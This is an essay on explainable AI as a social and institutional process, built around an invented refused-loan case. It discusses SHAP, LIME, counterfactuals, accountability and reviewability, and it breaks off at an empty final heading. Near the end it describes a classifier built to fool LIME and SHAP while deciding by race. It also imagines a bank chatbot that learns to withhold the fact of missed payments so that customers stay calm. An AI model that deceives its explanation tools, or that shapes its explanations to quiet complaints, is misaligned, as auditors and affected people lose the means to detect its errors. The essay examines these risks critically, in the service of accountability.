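# Explaining AI systems as a social process: participation, oversight and institutional accountability

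## What an AI explanation is and who asks for one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). MYCIN could list the rules it had used because people had written them by hand. Most present-day systems learn their patterns from data, and the result can be millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. Engineers call such a model a black box.

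Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI models when they make decisions about people, and those people want to know the reasons for the decisions. In most explainable AI (XAI) research, the explanation is something a second program computes from the model. Some researchers object that explaining is an exchange between people, and that whether an explanation works depends on who gives it, who receives it and what the recipient can do next. Evaluating that objection requires knowing what the computed explanations contain.

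An explanation answers the question of why or how a system produced an output. The explainer gives it and the explainee receives it; either may be a person, a group or a machine. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output, and it varies with the person. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) notes that specialists may be able to follow a small network of probabilities, while laypeople would be more comfortable with a few weighted factors. Transparency is how much an organisation reveals about a system, its data and its purpose. A bank that published every number in its credit model would be very transparent, but its customers would not understand the model any better. These terms are not used consistently. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses "explainable" and "interpretable"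 more or less interchangeably and notes that other scholars keep them strictly apart.

### One refused loan

In an invented example, Nadia applies to her bank for a loan. The bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20 per cent. The average estimate for past applicants is 12 per cent. Nadia's is 28 per cent, so the bank turns her down. An explanation program then splits her 28 per cent estimate into parts.

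| Input | Nadia's value | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average applicant) | | 12 |
| Credit card balance | 85% of her limit | +9 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | +6 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | +4 |
| Income | £31,000 | −3 |
| Estimated default risk | | 28 |

This is an additive feature attribution, where "feature" means an input. It is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after the model has produced its output, and local, meaning that it explains only this one output. A global explanation, by contrast, describes how the model behaves in general. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods share this form of a base value plus one number for each input. They proposed a version called SHAP, in which these values add up to the model's output.

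SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. It starts from 12 per cent, the expected estimate when none of Nadia's inputs are known. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how far the expected estimate moves at each step, which can depend on the order. Suppose the card balance adds 6 points when it comes before the missed payments and 12 when it comes after them, because a high balance raises the model's estimate more for someone who has missed payments. Suppose also that the other two inputs don't affect these figures. SHAP averages over all 24 possible orders, and the balance comes before the missed payments in half of them, so its average contribution is 9 points.

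LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced, produces a similar list in a different way. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to the results. The contributions it lists need not add up exactly to the score.

Both methods replace the model with something simpler, which raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation describes the whole model, and ask only that it hold for cases similar to the one being explained. Explanations can fall short of even this standard. Martens and colleagues give the examples of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't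 use it, and an approximate SHAP calculation that yields different sets of important inputs when run twice.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution doesn't show what the model would return if Nadia's card balance were smaller. The 9 points attributed to her balance compare her with an applicant whose card balance the model isn't given. Nadia will probably subtract those 9 points from her score of 28, get 19, which is below the refusal line, and conclude that she should pay down the card. But with her balance at 40 per cent of the limit, the invented model returns 22, which is still a refusal.

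People do seem to make this mistake, though the evidence is limited. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed the participants a SHAP attribution and asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, whether raising an input would raise or lower the score, and what the applicant could change to reach a particular score. The answers to the first two questions are in the attribution, and the participants generally got those right. Four of the nine also used the sign and size of a contribution to judge which way the input should move, and three inferred a plan of action from the chart. A sample of nine is too small to establish how common the mistake is, but in these interviews it arose when people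 read the displayed numbers correctly and then filled in the missing information with guesses about how the method worked.

### Other kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Nadia's might read, "If your card balance had been 25 per cent of your limit, your estimate would have been 19 and the bank would have lent to you." Another, equally true, could combine a balance at 40 per cent with eighteen months in the job. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. They also suggest offering several counterfactuals, since the smallest change on paper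 may be one the person cannot make.

Counterfactuals leave out other things. Neither of Nadia's mentions missed payments, which made the second-largest contribution to her score. Yet seven of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that the inputs in the smallest set of changes were the most important. Somebody also has to choose which counterfactual the applicant sees. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but does not tell her that the model would have approved her if she were a man. The explanation is accurate, but it leaves out the one fact on which she could have based a complaint.

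The bank could instead use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. Lundberg and Lee, who work on explaining complex models, say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For example, an invented scorecard might start at 10 points, add 8 if the card balance exceeds 75 per cent of the limit, add 5 for each missed payment in the past year, add 4 for less than a year in the job, subtract 1 for every full £10,000 of income, and refuse anyone who scores above 20. Nadia scores 29. She can check the sum and dispute an entry. She can also work out that paying down the card would leave her at 21, still too high, while waiting until the missed payments are more than a year old would bring her to 19. She doesn't need a second program to explain the decision, so the explanation is completely faithful to the model. Lenders may still prefer a complex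 model if it predicts defaults better. The scorecard also doesn't show why the bank chose 20 as the cutoff.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write out reasons for their own outputs. Asked to assess Nadia's application, such a model might write that the missed payments counted against her. It generates that sentence as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the missed payments, rather than her postcode, affected the assessment. The stated reasons may match what produced the assessment, but their fluency is not evidence of whether they do.

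### Five people ask about Nadia's loan

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses a common division of the people who want explanations into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In Nadia's case, the loan officer is the user and Nadia is the affected party. The bank, acting through its risk committee, is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

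| Who asks | What they would ask | What the attribution offers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Are the facts about me right, and what would get me the loan? | It displays the recorded facts, so she can spot an error. It does not tell her what change would be enough. |
| Loan officer | Should I accept this recommendation for this person? | It lists what the model weighed. It does not tell him whether the estimate is any good. |
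| Developer | Has the model learned a fluke in the data? | A strange input near the top of the list is a clue. One case is rarely enough. |
| Risk committee | Do the refusals make sense across all our lending, and is 20 per cent the right line? | Nothing on either point. |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat groups of applicants lawfully, and who answers for it if not? | Nothing on either point. |

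Developers are better placed to use an explanation than most other people who receive one. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of held-out test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism group, so the program had learned a quirk of the collection. An engineer who sees this knows what is wrong and has the access needed to fix it.

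The rest need different kinds of explanation. Arya and colleagues work through a loan case much like Nadia's and suggest showing the loan officer similar applicants from the past. For the bank executive they recommend a global explanation, in which a simple model approximates the whole of the complicated one. Both suggestions are sensible, but they assume that the bank wants its staff to know how the system works. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a set of interviews at banks and supervisory authorities, describes a bank that deliberately gave the employees who used its AI system no detailed view of how it worked, in case they gamed it. The interviews also revealed a more basic difficulty, because banks had to apply fixed lending standards whatever the AI system indicated, and those standards accounted for most refusals of consumer loans. If Nadia had been refused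 under one of those standards, her attribution would accurately explain a score that had no effect on the decision.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that sorting people by role, as the table above does, confuses what they know with what they need. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without sharing the developer's training, and an affected person may know things about the decision's setting that no engineer does. The objection is sound, and it implies a wider range of questions, which makes the attribution even less adequate. Research described in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) drew on interviews with 20 designers and collected more than 50 kinds of question that users ask AI systems.

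### Oversight and accountability

Even a suitable answer would be of little use to any of the five if they could not act on it. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. A loan officer who can read Nadia's breakdown but cannot overturn the refusal is not overseeing the system. An officer who has the authority may still fail through overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Explanations can contribute to overreliance. Martens and colleagues warn that people may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what they already believe. An officer convinced that card debt makes a borrower risky will find Nadia's breakdown persuasive, even if the two missed payments belong to another customer with the same name.

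Accountability brings in people outside the bank. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The relationship usually has three steps. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. Then the forum can ask questions. Last, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish but may still secure redress. Some scholars would drop the last step from the definition, but Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from just providing information.

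On this definition, accountability differs from transparency, because a bank can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. It also differs from consultation, which gathers views to inform a decision beforehand, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

If Nadia took her case to an ombudsman, the attribution would cover only a small part of the first step. The ombudsman would want the bank to explain its own conduct: why it relies on this model, who chose 20 per cent, and whether anyone checked the missed payments before the letter went out. No program can compute those answers from the model, so someone at the bank has to give them to someone entitled to ask further questions. An explanation can therefore be faithful and easy to read and still leave the refusal unchanged. For Nadia's loan and for AI systems generally, an explanation should be judged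 by whether it lets anyone correct the system or call its owner to account.

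## The argument that explaining is a social process

Researchers who call explaining a social process start from a problem like Nadia's. A program can accurately list what affected her score and still not answer her question. They disagree about how much follows from this. Some conclude only that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it. Others hold that the explainer and the recipient build an understanding together, so nobody can fully prepare it beforehand. A few deny that a model contains any explanation until people start interpreting it.

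These writers seldom set the argument out step by step, but most versions of it rest on something like the following premises.

1. An explanation answers a question that somebody has.
2. One output can raise several questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for another. Nadia may want to know why the bank refused her and lent to her colleague, or whether it had her records right.
3. An answer explains something only if the person who asked comes to understand it.
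4. What she comes to understand depends on what she already knows and what she wants to do, and an explainer often learns this only by talking to her.
5. The rules and habits of the place where they talk settle who may ask, who has to answer and when the conversation ends.

If all five premises are true, nobody can tell whether an explanation works by studying only the model and the computed account of it. Hardly anyone disputes that explanations answer questions or that people ask different ones. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for bringing XAI methods into one framework, notes that people may ask for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern. The first problem is the premise about understanding, which makes the explainee's understanding the test of an explanation without clearly requiring the explanation to be true.

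### Explanations that suit their audience

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and he calls the alternative the foil. Nadia's SHAP attribution also has a foil, the average applicant, whose estimate was 16 points below hers, but nobody chose it with her in mind. She cares about how she compares with the refusal line at 20 or with the colleague who got a loan, and the attribution makes neither comparison.

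People also select which causes to mention. An event may have countless causes, and explainers pick one or two, partly because of their biases. A loan officer who says "it was the missed payments" and leaves out the card balance, which counted for more, is doing what people ordinarily do. Selection makes an explanation short enough to use, but it can also let an explainer with a stake in the outcome pick the convenient cause.

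Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, which is a problem when explaining systems that learn correlations. If the officer tells Nadia that heavy card debt makes people default, she will probably prefer that to a statistic, but the model has learned only that the two go together. The only causal claim he can justify is that her balance raised her score. Miller does say that truth and likelihood matter in explanation, but a designer who considered only what satisfies people would have a reason to let the officer say that debt causes default.

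Finally, Miller describes explanations as social, meaning that one party transfers knowledge to another in a conversation and chooses what to say based on what the other seems to believe. He illustrates this with an invented program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. When the user asks how it got to eight, it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks for the basis for saying that spiders have eight legs, and it cites its training data, in which almost every eight-legged animal was labelled a spider. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods.

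The program's remarks about legs describe how it handled this picture. Its remark about the training data is about work that people did earlier, and its reply about the octopus is about what its designers built it for. An attribution method would not provide either of these last two explanations. Nadia likewise asks first about her own figures, then about the past borrowers in the data, and then about the bank's reasons for using such a model at all.

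Miller's findings are compatible with computing explanations. A bank could accept all of them and have its software pick two causes, phrase them as a contrast with a successful applicant, and send Nadia the result in a letter. The letter would be better than the table of contributions, but she still couldn't reply to it.

### Building an understanding together

Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*, think that the idea of explanation as a transfer misses what happens when people explain things to each other. They organised a four-day meeting in Japan around the proposal that explainer and explainee both actively shape an explanation. They argue that the properties Miller stresses mostly concern the reasoning an explanation should support, and that a theory of explaining also needs an account of the interaction. Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) develop the idea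 over more than 600 pages in *Social Explainable AI*, an open-access book that came out of the meeting, and call the joint activity co-construction.

It depends on monitoring and scaffolding, two habits that Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) take from research on tutoring in *Adaptation*, a chapter of that book. Monitoring is watching for signs of whether the other person has followed, such as a nod, a frown or a question that misses the point. Scaffolding is temporary help with something slightly beyond what a learner could manage alone, and the helper withdraws it once the learner can do without it. An explainer cannot see directly what the explainee understands, so she estimates it, compares the estimate with what she wants the explainee to understand, and chooses her next sentence to narrow the gap. Her estimate changes as they talk, and her goal may change too.

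Suppose the loan officer starts by telling Nadia that her card balance and two missed payments pushed up her estimate. She says that she has never missed a payment. He had thought she needed help with how the model worked, but now he learns that she doubts the record, and the question becomes whose missed payments these are. Studying the model couldn't have prepared him for that question, which she could raise only after hearing what he had on file. The most persuasive feature of co-construction is that the parties sometimes find out what needs explaining only during the conversation.

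There is good evidence that monitoring matters when people instruct each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych reported in 2004 that pairs who built Lego models together made eight times as many errors when they could not monitor each other at all. However, building a Lego model is very different from understanding a credit score, and success is easy to see because the model either matches or doesn't. Whether co-construction helps people with AI systems has to be tested separately.

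The framework's second level concerns the wider setting. Främling and colleagues include a talk by Anna-Lisa Vollmer on the psychologist Jerome Bruner's studies of parents reading picture books with small children. The parent calls for attention, asks what the picture shows, waits for a babble, and supplies the word. Little changes in the routine except the name of the object, so the child can pick up the name. If the child cannot yet take a turn, the parent takes it for her. Explaining among adults has routines too. The linguist Miriam Morek, who studied children's explanations at home and at school, identified five jobs that speakers carry out together. A computed attribution does part of one of them. The five jobs are establishing that the topic is relevant, settling what needs explaining, setting out the relations or causes, closing the explanation, and moving on to other talk.

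A bank's routine makes the officer the expert who answers Nadia's questions, and she is less likely to contradict him than a colleague would be. He has perhaps ten minutes and may not be allowed to discuss why the cutoff is 20. None of this comes from their personalities or the model, but it affects what she can learn as much as his skill does.

Rohlfing and colleagues want machines to take part in such exchanges. They define social explainable AI as systems that adapt their explanations to the user step by step during an interaction in which both human and machine are active. The systems should take account of the different roles people have in different settings, build on what each side has contributed, and use more than one channel, such as speech and pictures. This is still far from common practice. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) objects that explanations are still artefacts that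 systems show to users, and argues that timing, tone, pacing and the repair of misunderstandings affect how people interpret them.

Co-construction does not seem to be a feature of every explanation, because people do learn from things that never respond to them. Nadia, in the loan example, could read the scorecard alone and learn that paying down her card would not be enough. Someone could call her reading a form of co-construction, but then the term would cover everything and be useless as guidance. The claim that explanations are co-constructed is much more plausible when the explainer does not know beforehand what the explainee needs.

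The other doubt is about the machine's role. A chatbot can rephrase its answer when Nadia sounds confused, but it can't find out whose missed payments are on her file unless the bank gives it access to the records, and it can't reverse the refusal unless the bank gives it the authority. If the framework is right that the wider setting determines what an explainer may do, then making the chatbot better at conversation doesn't change the more important limit on what it can do.

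### Explanation inside organisations

Other researchers reached a similar position by studying organisations. They call AI systems sociotechnical, meaning that the technology, the people who work with it and the rules they work under have to be studied as one system.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) criticises the belief that people can hold a system to account once they can look inside it. Disclosure may have no effect if nobody who receives it has any power over the discloser. An organisation can also bury the important facts in a mass of documents, and a view of a system on one day does not show how it changes afterwards. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji build on this critique in *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026), arguing that visibility does not produce accountability if the people affected have no power to make claims or seek remedies.

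Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, researchers in human-centred XAI, describe the problem as a sociotechnical gap. The phrase comes from Mark Ackerman's earlier work on software for groups and refers to the gap between what people need from each other and what the technology can support. A loan officer deciding whether to accept a recommendation may want to know what his colleagues did with similar ones. The model has no record of that, so an explanation computed from the model alone will leave it out. Ehsan, Riedl and their co-authors have proposed showing such information beside the output, which they call social transparency.

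In *Social Construction of XAI* (2022), Ehsan and Riedl also question whether the field should aim for a single definition of explainability. They draw on the sociology of technology, which has shown that different groups can understand a new machine quite differently before one design and one meaning become standard. Fixing the definition early would favour the groups already in the discussion, who are mostly engineers.

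That worry is reasonable in a research field, where several definitions can coexist for years, but it is a poor guide for anyone who has to enforce a rule. If a regulator tells banks to explain their refusals without defining "explain", each bank will be free to adopt the definition that is cheapest to meet, so any particular duty to explain needs a definition that the bank did not write.

An older tradition of fieldwork looks at how people at work explain themselves to one another. Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) named the study of the methods people use to make their everyday conduct intelligible to others. Garfinkel called conduct "accountable" when other members of the setting could recognise and report it. His team tried to use a psychiatric outpatient clinic's files for a statistical study and found them full of gaps. He attributed the gaps to the files' purpose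 rather than to carelessness. Staff kept the files so that a colleague who knew the clinic could later see that they had dealt properly with the patient, and the files were good enough for that.

Suppose the loan officer overrides the model and writes in the file that the missed payments belong to another customer. Whoever opens the file next can see why he made the decision, and can ask him how he checked and whether he told anyone about the mix-up. This is looser than accountability as Bovens defines it, because a colleague usually has no formal standing to judge him or impose consequences. But if staff have time to read each other's notes, they would be the first to notice many errors.

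*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats explaining an AI output as teamwork in which several people combine what they know. It makes managers responsible for deciding when staff may look for an explanation and how much time they may spend on it. In its account, a human intermediary also conveys explanations to the people affected. On this view, a bank that buys an excellent explanation program but allows staff only four minutes for each application has not made its lending explainable.

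### The claim that the model contains no explanation

Morreale and colleagues reject a view that all of these writers could accept, that the model has some workings and an explanation reports on them. They dispute three assumptions that they attribute to mainstream XAI: that the thing to be explained exists inside the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that neither the tools nor the person doing the explaining has much effect on the findings.

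The argument draws on the philosopher Karen Barad, who in turn draws on the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr argued that a quantum object can't be adequately described as purely a wave or purely a particle, and that what an experimenter observes depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad generalised this into a philosophy called agential realism, which holds that observer, instrument and object have no fixed boundaries before a practice brings them together. Each practice draws a boundary, called an "agential cut", that makes some things visible and excludes others.

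Morreale and colleagues put the contrast into symbols. On the ordinary view, a tool *A* produces a rendering of the model *M*, and a human *H* reads the rendering and arrives at an explanation *E*:

*E* = ψ<sub>H</sub>(φ<sub>A</sub>(*M*))

If the tool works like a clear lens, φ<sub>A</sub> changes nothing. If it works like an imperfect mirror, it distorts the model somewhat, but there is still an original to recover. On their alternative, each act of interpretation has a result δ that depends on four things at once, the last of which is the context *C*:

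δ<sub>i</sub> = D(*M*, *A*<sub>i</sub>, *H*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>i</sub>)

An explanation then comes from comparing several such results, and no single result contains it. The process also changes the interpreter.

Morreale and colleagues' best evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by taking it apart. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers construct artificial units called features, each intended to have one meaning. They build a replacement model from these features that approximates the original. They then trace how the features lead to an output, prune the resulting graph until a person can read it, and group related features under a label. Morreale and colleagues looked at one group that researchers had labelled "Michael Jordan". Some of its features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones,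 Michael Jackson and air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. The researchers who developed the method concede they cannot guarantee that the replacement model has learned the same mechanisms as the original.

This example counts strongly against the view that the labels were already in the network before anyone interpreted it. It gives less support to the claim that the network contains nothing for a label to get wrong. The label is bad because the features respond to air conditioners. They do so however anyone interprets them, and a researcher who had never heard of Michael Jordan could confirm it by running the same inputs.

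A similar difficulty affects a case that Morreale and colleagues invent to illustrate their approach. A developer wants to know how a music-generating model treats the idea of "sacred" music. She changes "sacred" to "religious" in the prompt, removes recordings from one region from the training catalogue, and has several people annotate the results. The comparison might show that organs and choirs appear only when the catalogue contains that region's music. As the theory predicts, people chose the comparison and decided what counted as sacred. But the finding would be useful only if the model really behaves that way when the catalogue changes. In the paper's notation, too, the result depends partly on the model, *M*, so it can change when the model is replaced even if the tool, the person and the context stay the same.

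A follower of Barad could answer that agential realism does not make every account equally valid. On this view, phenomena are real and limit what people who study them can find. That answer is consistent, but it makes the claim much less radical. The remaining claim is that people choose the questions, instruments and categories, and that the answers are expressed in those terms. Shapley values illustrate this. If the bank compared Nadia with approved applicants, whose average estimate might be 8 per cent, her contributions would have to add up to 20 points instead of 16. Both lists could be faithful, but each exists only because someone chose a comparison.

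Morreale and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that a single interpretability method can yield several incompatible explanations of the same network. This is evidence against there being one correct explanation, but it doesn't show that all explanations are equally good, since each of these had to pass the method's own test against the network.

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, whom they quote with approval, goes furthest, arguing that human and machine abstractions have no common measure, so there may be nothing inside the black box to translate. That could be true of some very large networks, but it is plainly false of a scorecard that adds five points for each missed payment.

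The ethical part of their argument is stronger than the metaphysical part. If explanations depend on choices, somebody made those choices and should answer for them. The bank chose to use the average applicant as the baseline and to count "missed payments" as an input but not the reason for missing them. It can't present these choices as discoveries about the model. Morreale and colleagues describe their framework as mainly conceptual and acknowledge that they have not tested it in a full case study.

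### The faithfulness objection

Many computer scientists object that an explanation fails if it misdescribes the model, even if everybody finds it helpful, and that its accuracy does not depend on who is listening.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect match would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other tenth, and a loan officer cannot know whether a given applicant's case is one of them. Rudin wants organisations to use models simple enough to read instead, and she doubts that they would usually lose much accuracy, at least where the inputs are meaningful. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American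 courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against approximations such as LIME, but it doesn't cover every partial statement about a model. The counterfactual about Nadia's card balance is exactly true of the bank's model, though it reveals very little about the rest of it. She is still right that an explanation should be judged by whether it matches what the model does. Mechanistic interpretability shares that standard but accepts the use of networks far too complex to write as a scorecard. Its researchers want to know which computation the network performs, regardless of who is asking.

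The social-process view is more vulnerable to this objection than its defenders usually admit. The loan officer compares what Nadia seems to understand with what he wants her to understand, and he stops when the two match. Nothing in this process checks whether what he wants her to understand is true of the model, so if he is mistaken, good monitoring and patient scaffolding will help him pass on the mistake.

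Some of the literature illustrates the problem unintentionally. In his talk at the Japanese meeting, Främling remarked that people who explain themselves often aim to convince the other person that their reasoning was rational. That is probably true, but it is an alarming model for software. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), which builds on Miller, leaves it to the explainee to decide whether an explanation is sound or sufficient. Nadia can decide whether an explanation is sufficient for her, but she can't judge whether it is sound because she can't see the model. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose Explanatory AI, in which generative systems serve as partners for human understanding rather than providers of transparency about the algorithm. They present it as a complement to ordinary XAI, but much depends on whether organisations would keep ordinary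 XAI once they had a more agreeable alternative.

Some researchers in the field recognise this danger. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that XAI research offers ideal conditions for producing deceptive explanations, and they demonstrate the problem in a user study. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, a chapter of the book Rohlfing co-edited, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) accept that the social character of these systems brings its own risks.

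This could happen without anyone planning it. The bank's chatbot might adapt to whatever keeps customers calm. If customers tend to argue when it mentions missed payments and stop arguing when it mentions card debt, then after some months it would mention card debt to nearly everyone. Customers would feel that they understand and complaints would fall, but people with somebody else's missed payments on their files would no longer find out about the error.

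### Faithful and still not enough

Defenders of the social-process view can reply that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who believes something false about a refusal doesn't understand it, so defenders who take their premise about understanding seriously must already require truth. Miller also insists on truth. The *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* lists a rule that an explanation should be true to the best of the explainer's knowledge. This standard is fair for a person but weak for an institution, because a loan officer can meet it by sincerely passing on a faulty attribution, which leaves Nadia no better off.

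So people need something outside the conversation to check the reply against. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) offers one possibility. Its prototype combines a large language model with provenance, a record of the data and steps that led to a result, so that users can build up an explanation by asking questions. The model may still misreport the record, but the record exists independently of the chat, so an auditor could compare the two.

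The reply is also right that faithfulness is not sufficient. If the two missed payments belong to another customer, an attribution that lists them is faithful to the model, but the score is still based on a false record. No test of the explanation against the model could detect this error, though Nadia can spot it immediately if someone shows her the entry and listens to what she says.

Rudin's remedy makes that exchange easier but doesn't remove the need for it. A scorecard shows Nadia how much the missed payments lowered her score, and she can take that to the bank without needing someone to interpret the model. She still needs the bank to review her file. If she asks about the cutoff, the answer must also be true, but about the bank's conduct rather than the model's workings.

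Miller's claim that explanations must suit their audience still holds after all this, mainly because it requires so little. Engineers can satisfy it by adding a better final step to their existing methods, and on its own it would not rule out the calming chatbot. The claim that no explanation exists in the model beforehand is false if it means that nothing about the model can make an explanation wrong. If it means only that people choose the comparison and the categories, it is correct, and Rudin could agree with it.

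The claim that the explainer and explainee build an understanding together is the one worth testing, but it needs some repairs. It should apply only where the explainer does not already know what the explainee needs, and the explainee's satisfaction cannot count as proof that the explanation was right. Anyone testing the claim also has to take its second level seriously. When Nadia says that the missed payments aren't hers, the officer learns something that no program could have computed from the model, but this helps her only if his job allows him to correct the file and rerun the application.

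## What accountability and the law require of an explanation

The loan officer can correct Nadia's file only if the bank allows it, and the bank has little reason to allow it unless somebody can insist on it. Bovens defines accountability as an actor answering to a forum, which suggests four things to check about any explanation: who owes it, who is entitled to it, what conduct it covers, and what can happen to the actor afterwards.

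A letter containing Nadia's attribution falls short on most of these. She has no right to question it, and the bank faces no consequences if it is wrong. If the bank bought its model, it is also unclear who owes her the explanation. The officer can blame the model, the bank can refer her to the supplier, and the supplier can reply that its contract is with the bank.

The explanation also has to suit the forum's powers. An ombudsman who can reverse one refusal needs Nadia's records and the bank's reasons. A regulator who can fine the bank or stop it using the model needs the results for thousands of applicants.

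### Explaining, justifying and reviewing

Explaining why the model returned 28 per cent is different from justifying the decision, which requires the bank to show why it was right to refuse her. If the model marks applicants down for being women, the bank can fully explain a refusal but has no justification for it. If the bank refuses everyone with less than a year in their job, it can try to justify that rule without mentioning the model.

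Neither task covers how the bank came to decide loans in this way, or whether it followed its own procedures. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that organisations should design the whole decision-making process, including what people do in it, so that an outsider can later reconstruct and assess it. They call this reviewability and take the idea from administrative law. When a court reviews a public body's decision, it needs records to check whether the body had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and considered the right things. It doesn't usually decide the case afresh.

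Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask for records at each stage. Nadia's bank would record why it wanted a model and who approved the cutoff, then what training data it used and how it tested the model. For each application, it would keep the inputs, the model version, the score and what the officer did. It would also record how it handled complaints.

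Such records could show that the bank had matched the missed payments to Nadia by name, without checking the address. An investigator could then find every other customer whose records the bank had matched in the same way, whom even a completely faithful explanation of Nadia's score would not identify.

Reviewability has its own weaknesses. The bank writes the records, so it can leave out anything it doesn't want to discuss, and detailed logs of what loan officers do can turn into surveillance of staff. Problems in the records also go uncorrected until someone with authority reads them.

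### When the explainer has something to lose

An engineer who runs LIME on her own program wants to know what is wrong with it, but a bank answering a complaint may mainly want the complaint to end. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg call the bank's kind of situation adversarial in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They argue that whoever produces a post-hoc explanation has to choose a method, its settings and often a comparison group. Different choices give different explanations of the same output, and usually nothing establishes which is correct. The bank makes these choices, and the person who complained can't see the model and so has no way to check them.

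This gives the bank a lot of freedom. In her invented figures, the card balance and the missed payments together add 15 points to her estimate. The missed payments account for 9 of those points if the method reveals them after the balance, but only 3 if it reveals them before. SHAP averages over the orders, but some published methods use only one. A bank that had never checked whose missed payments these were could choose the order that makes them look minor. The list would still add up to 28, so she couldn't detect this by checking the sum.

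Some explainers could go further and build a model that deceives the explanation method, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods test a model on altered copies of a person's record, many of which don't resemble any real person. The researchers built a classifier that detected these copies and classified them without using race. It classified real defendants by race alone, while the explanations could attribute its decisions to a harmless input.

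Bordt and colleagues observe that an examiner with full access to the model and data doesn't need the bank's explanation, because she can test the model directly. She could change the sex recorded on a thousand applications and see whether the scores moved. People without that access have to rely on the explanation, and they are the least able to check it.

The bank's interests sometimes align with Nadia's. It loses money when it turns away a good borrower, so it would probably want to know if the missed payments belong to someone else. It has much less reason to want applicants to discover that its model discriminates. A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by setting the method and comparison group in advance, but somebody would still have to check that the bank used them.

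### Whether an accurate system needs explaining

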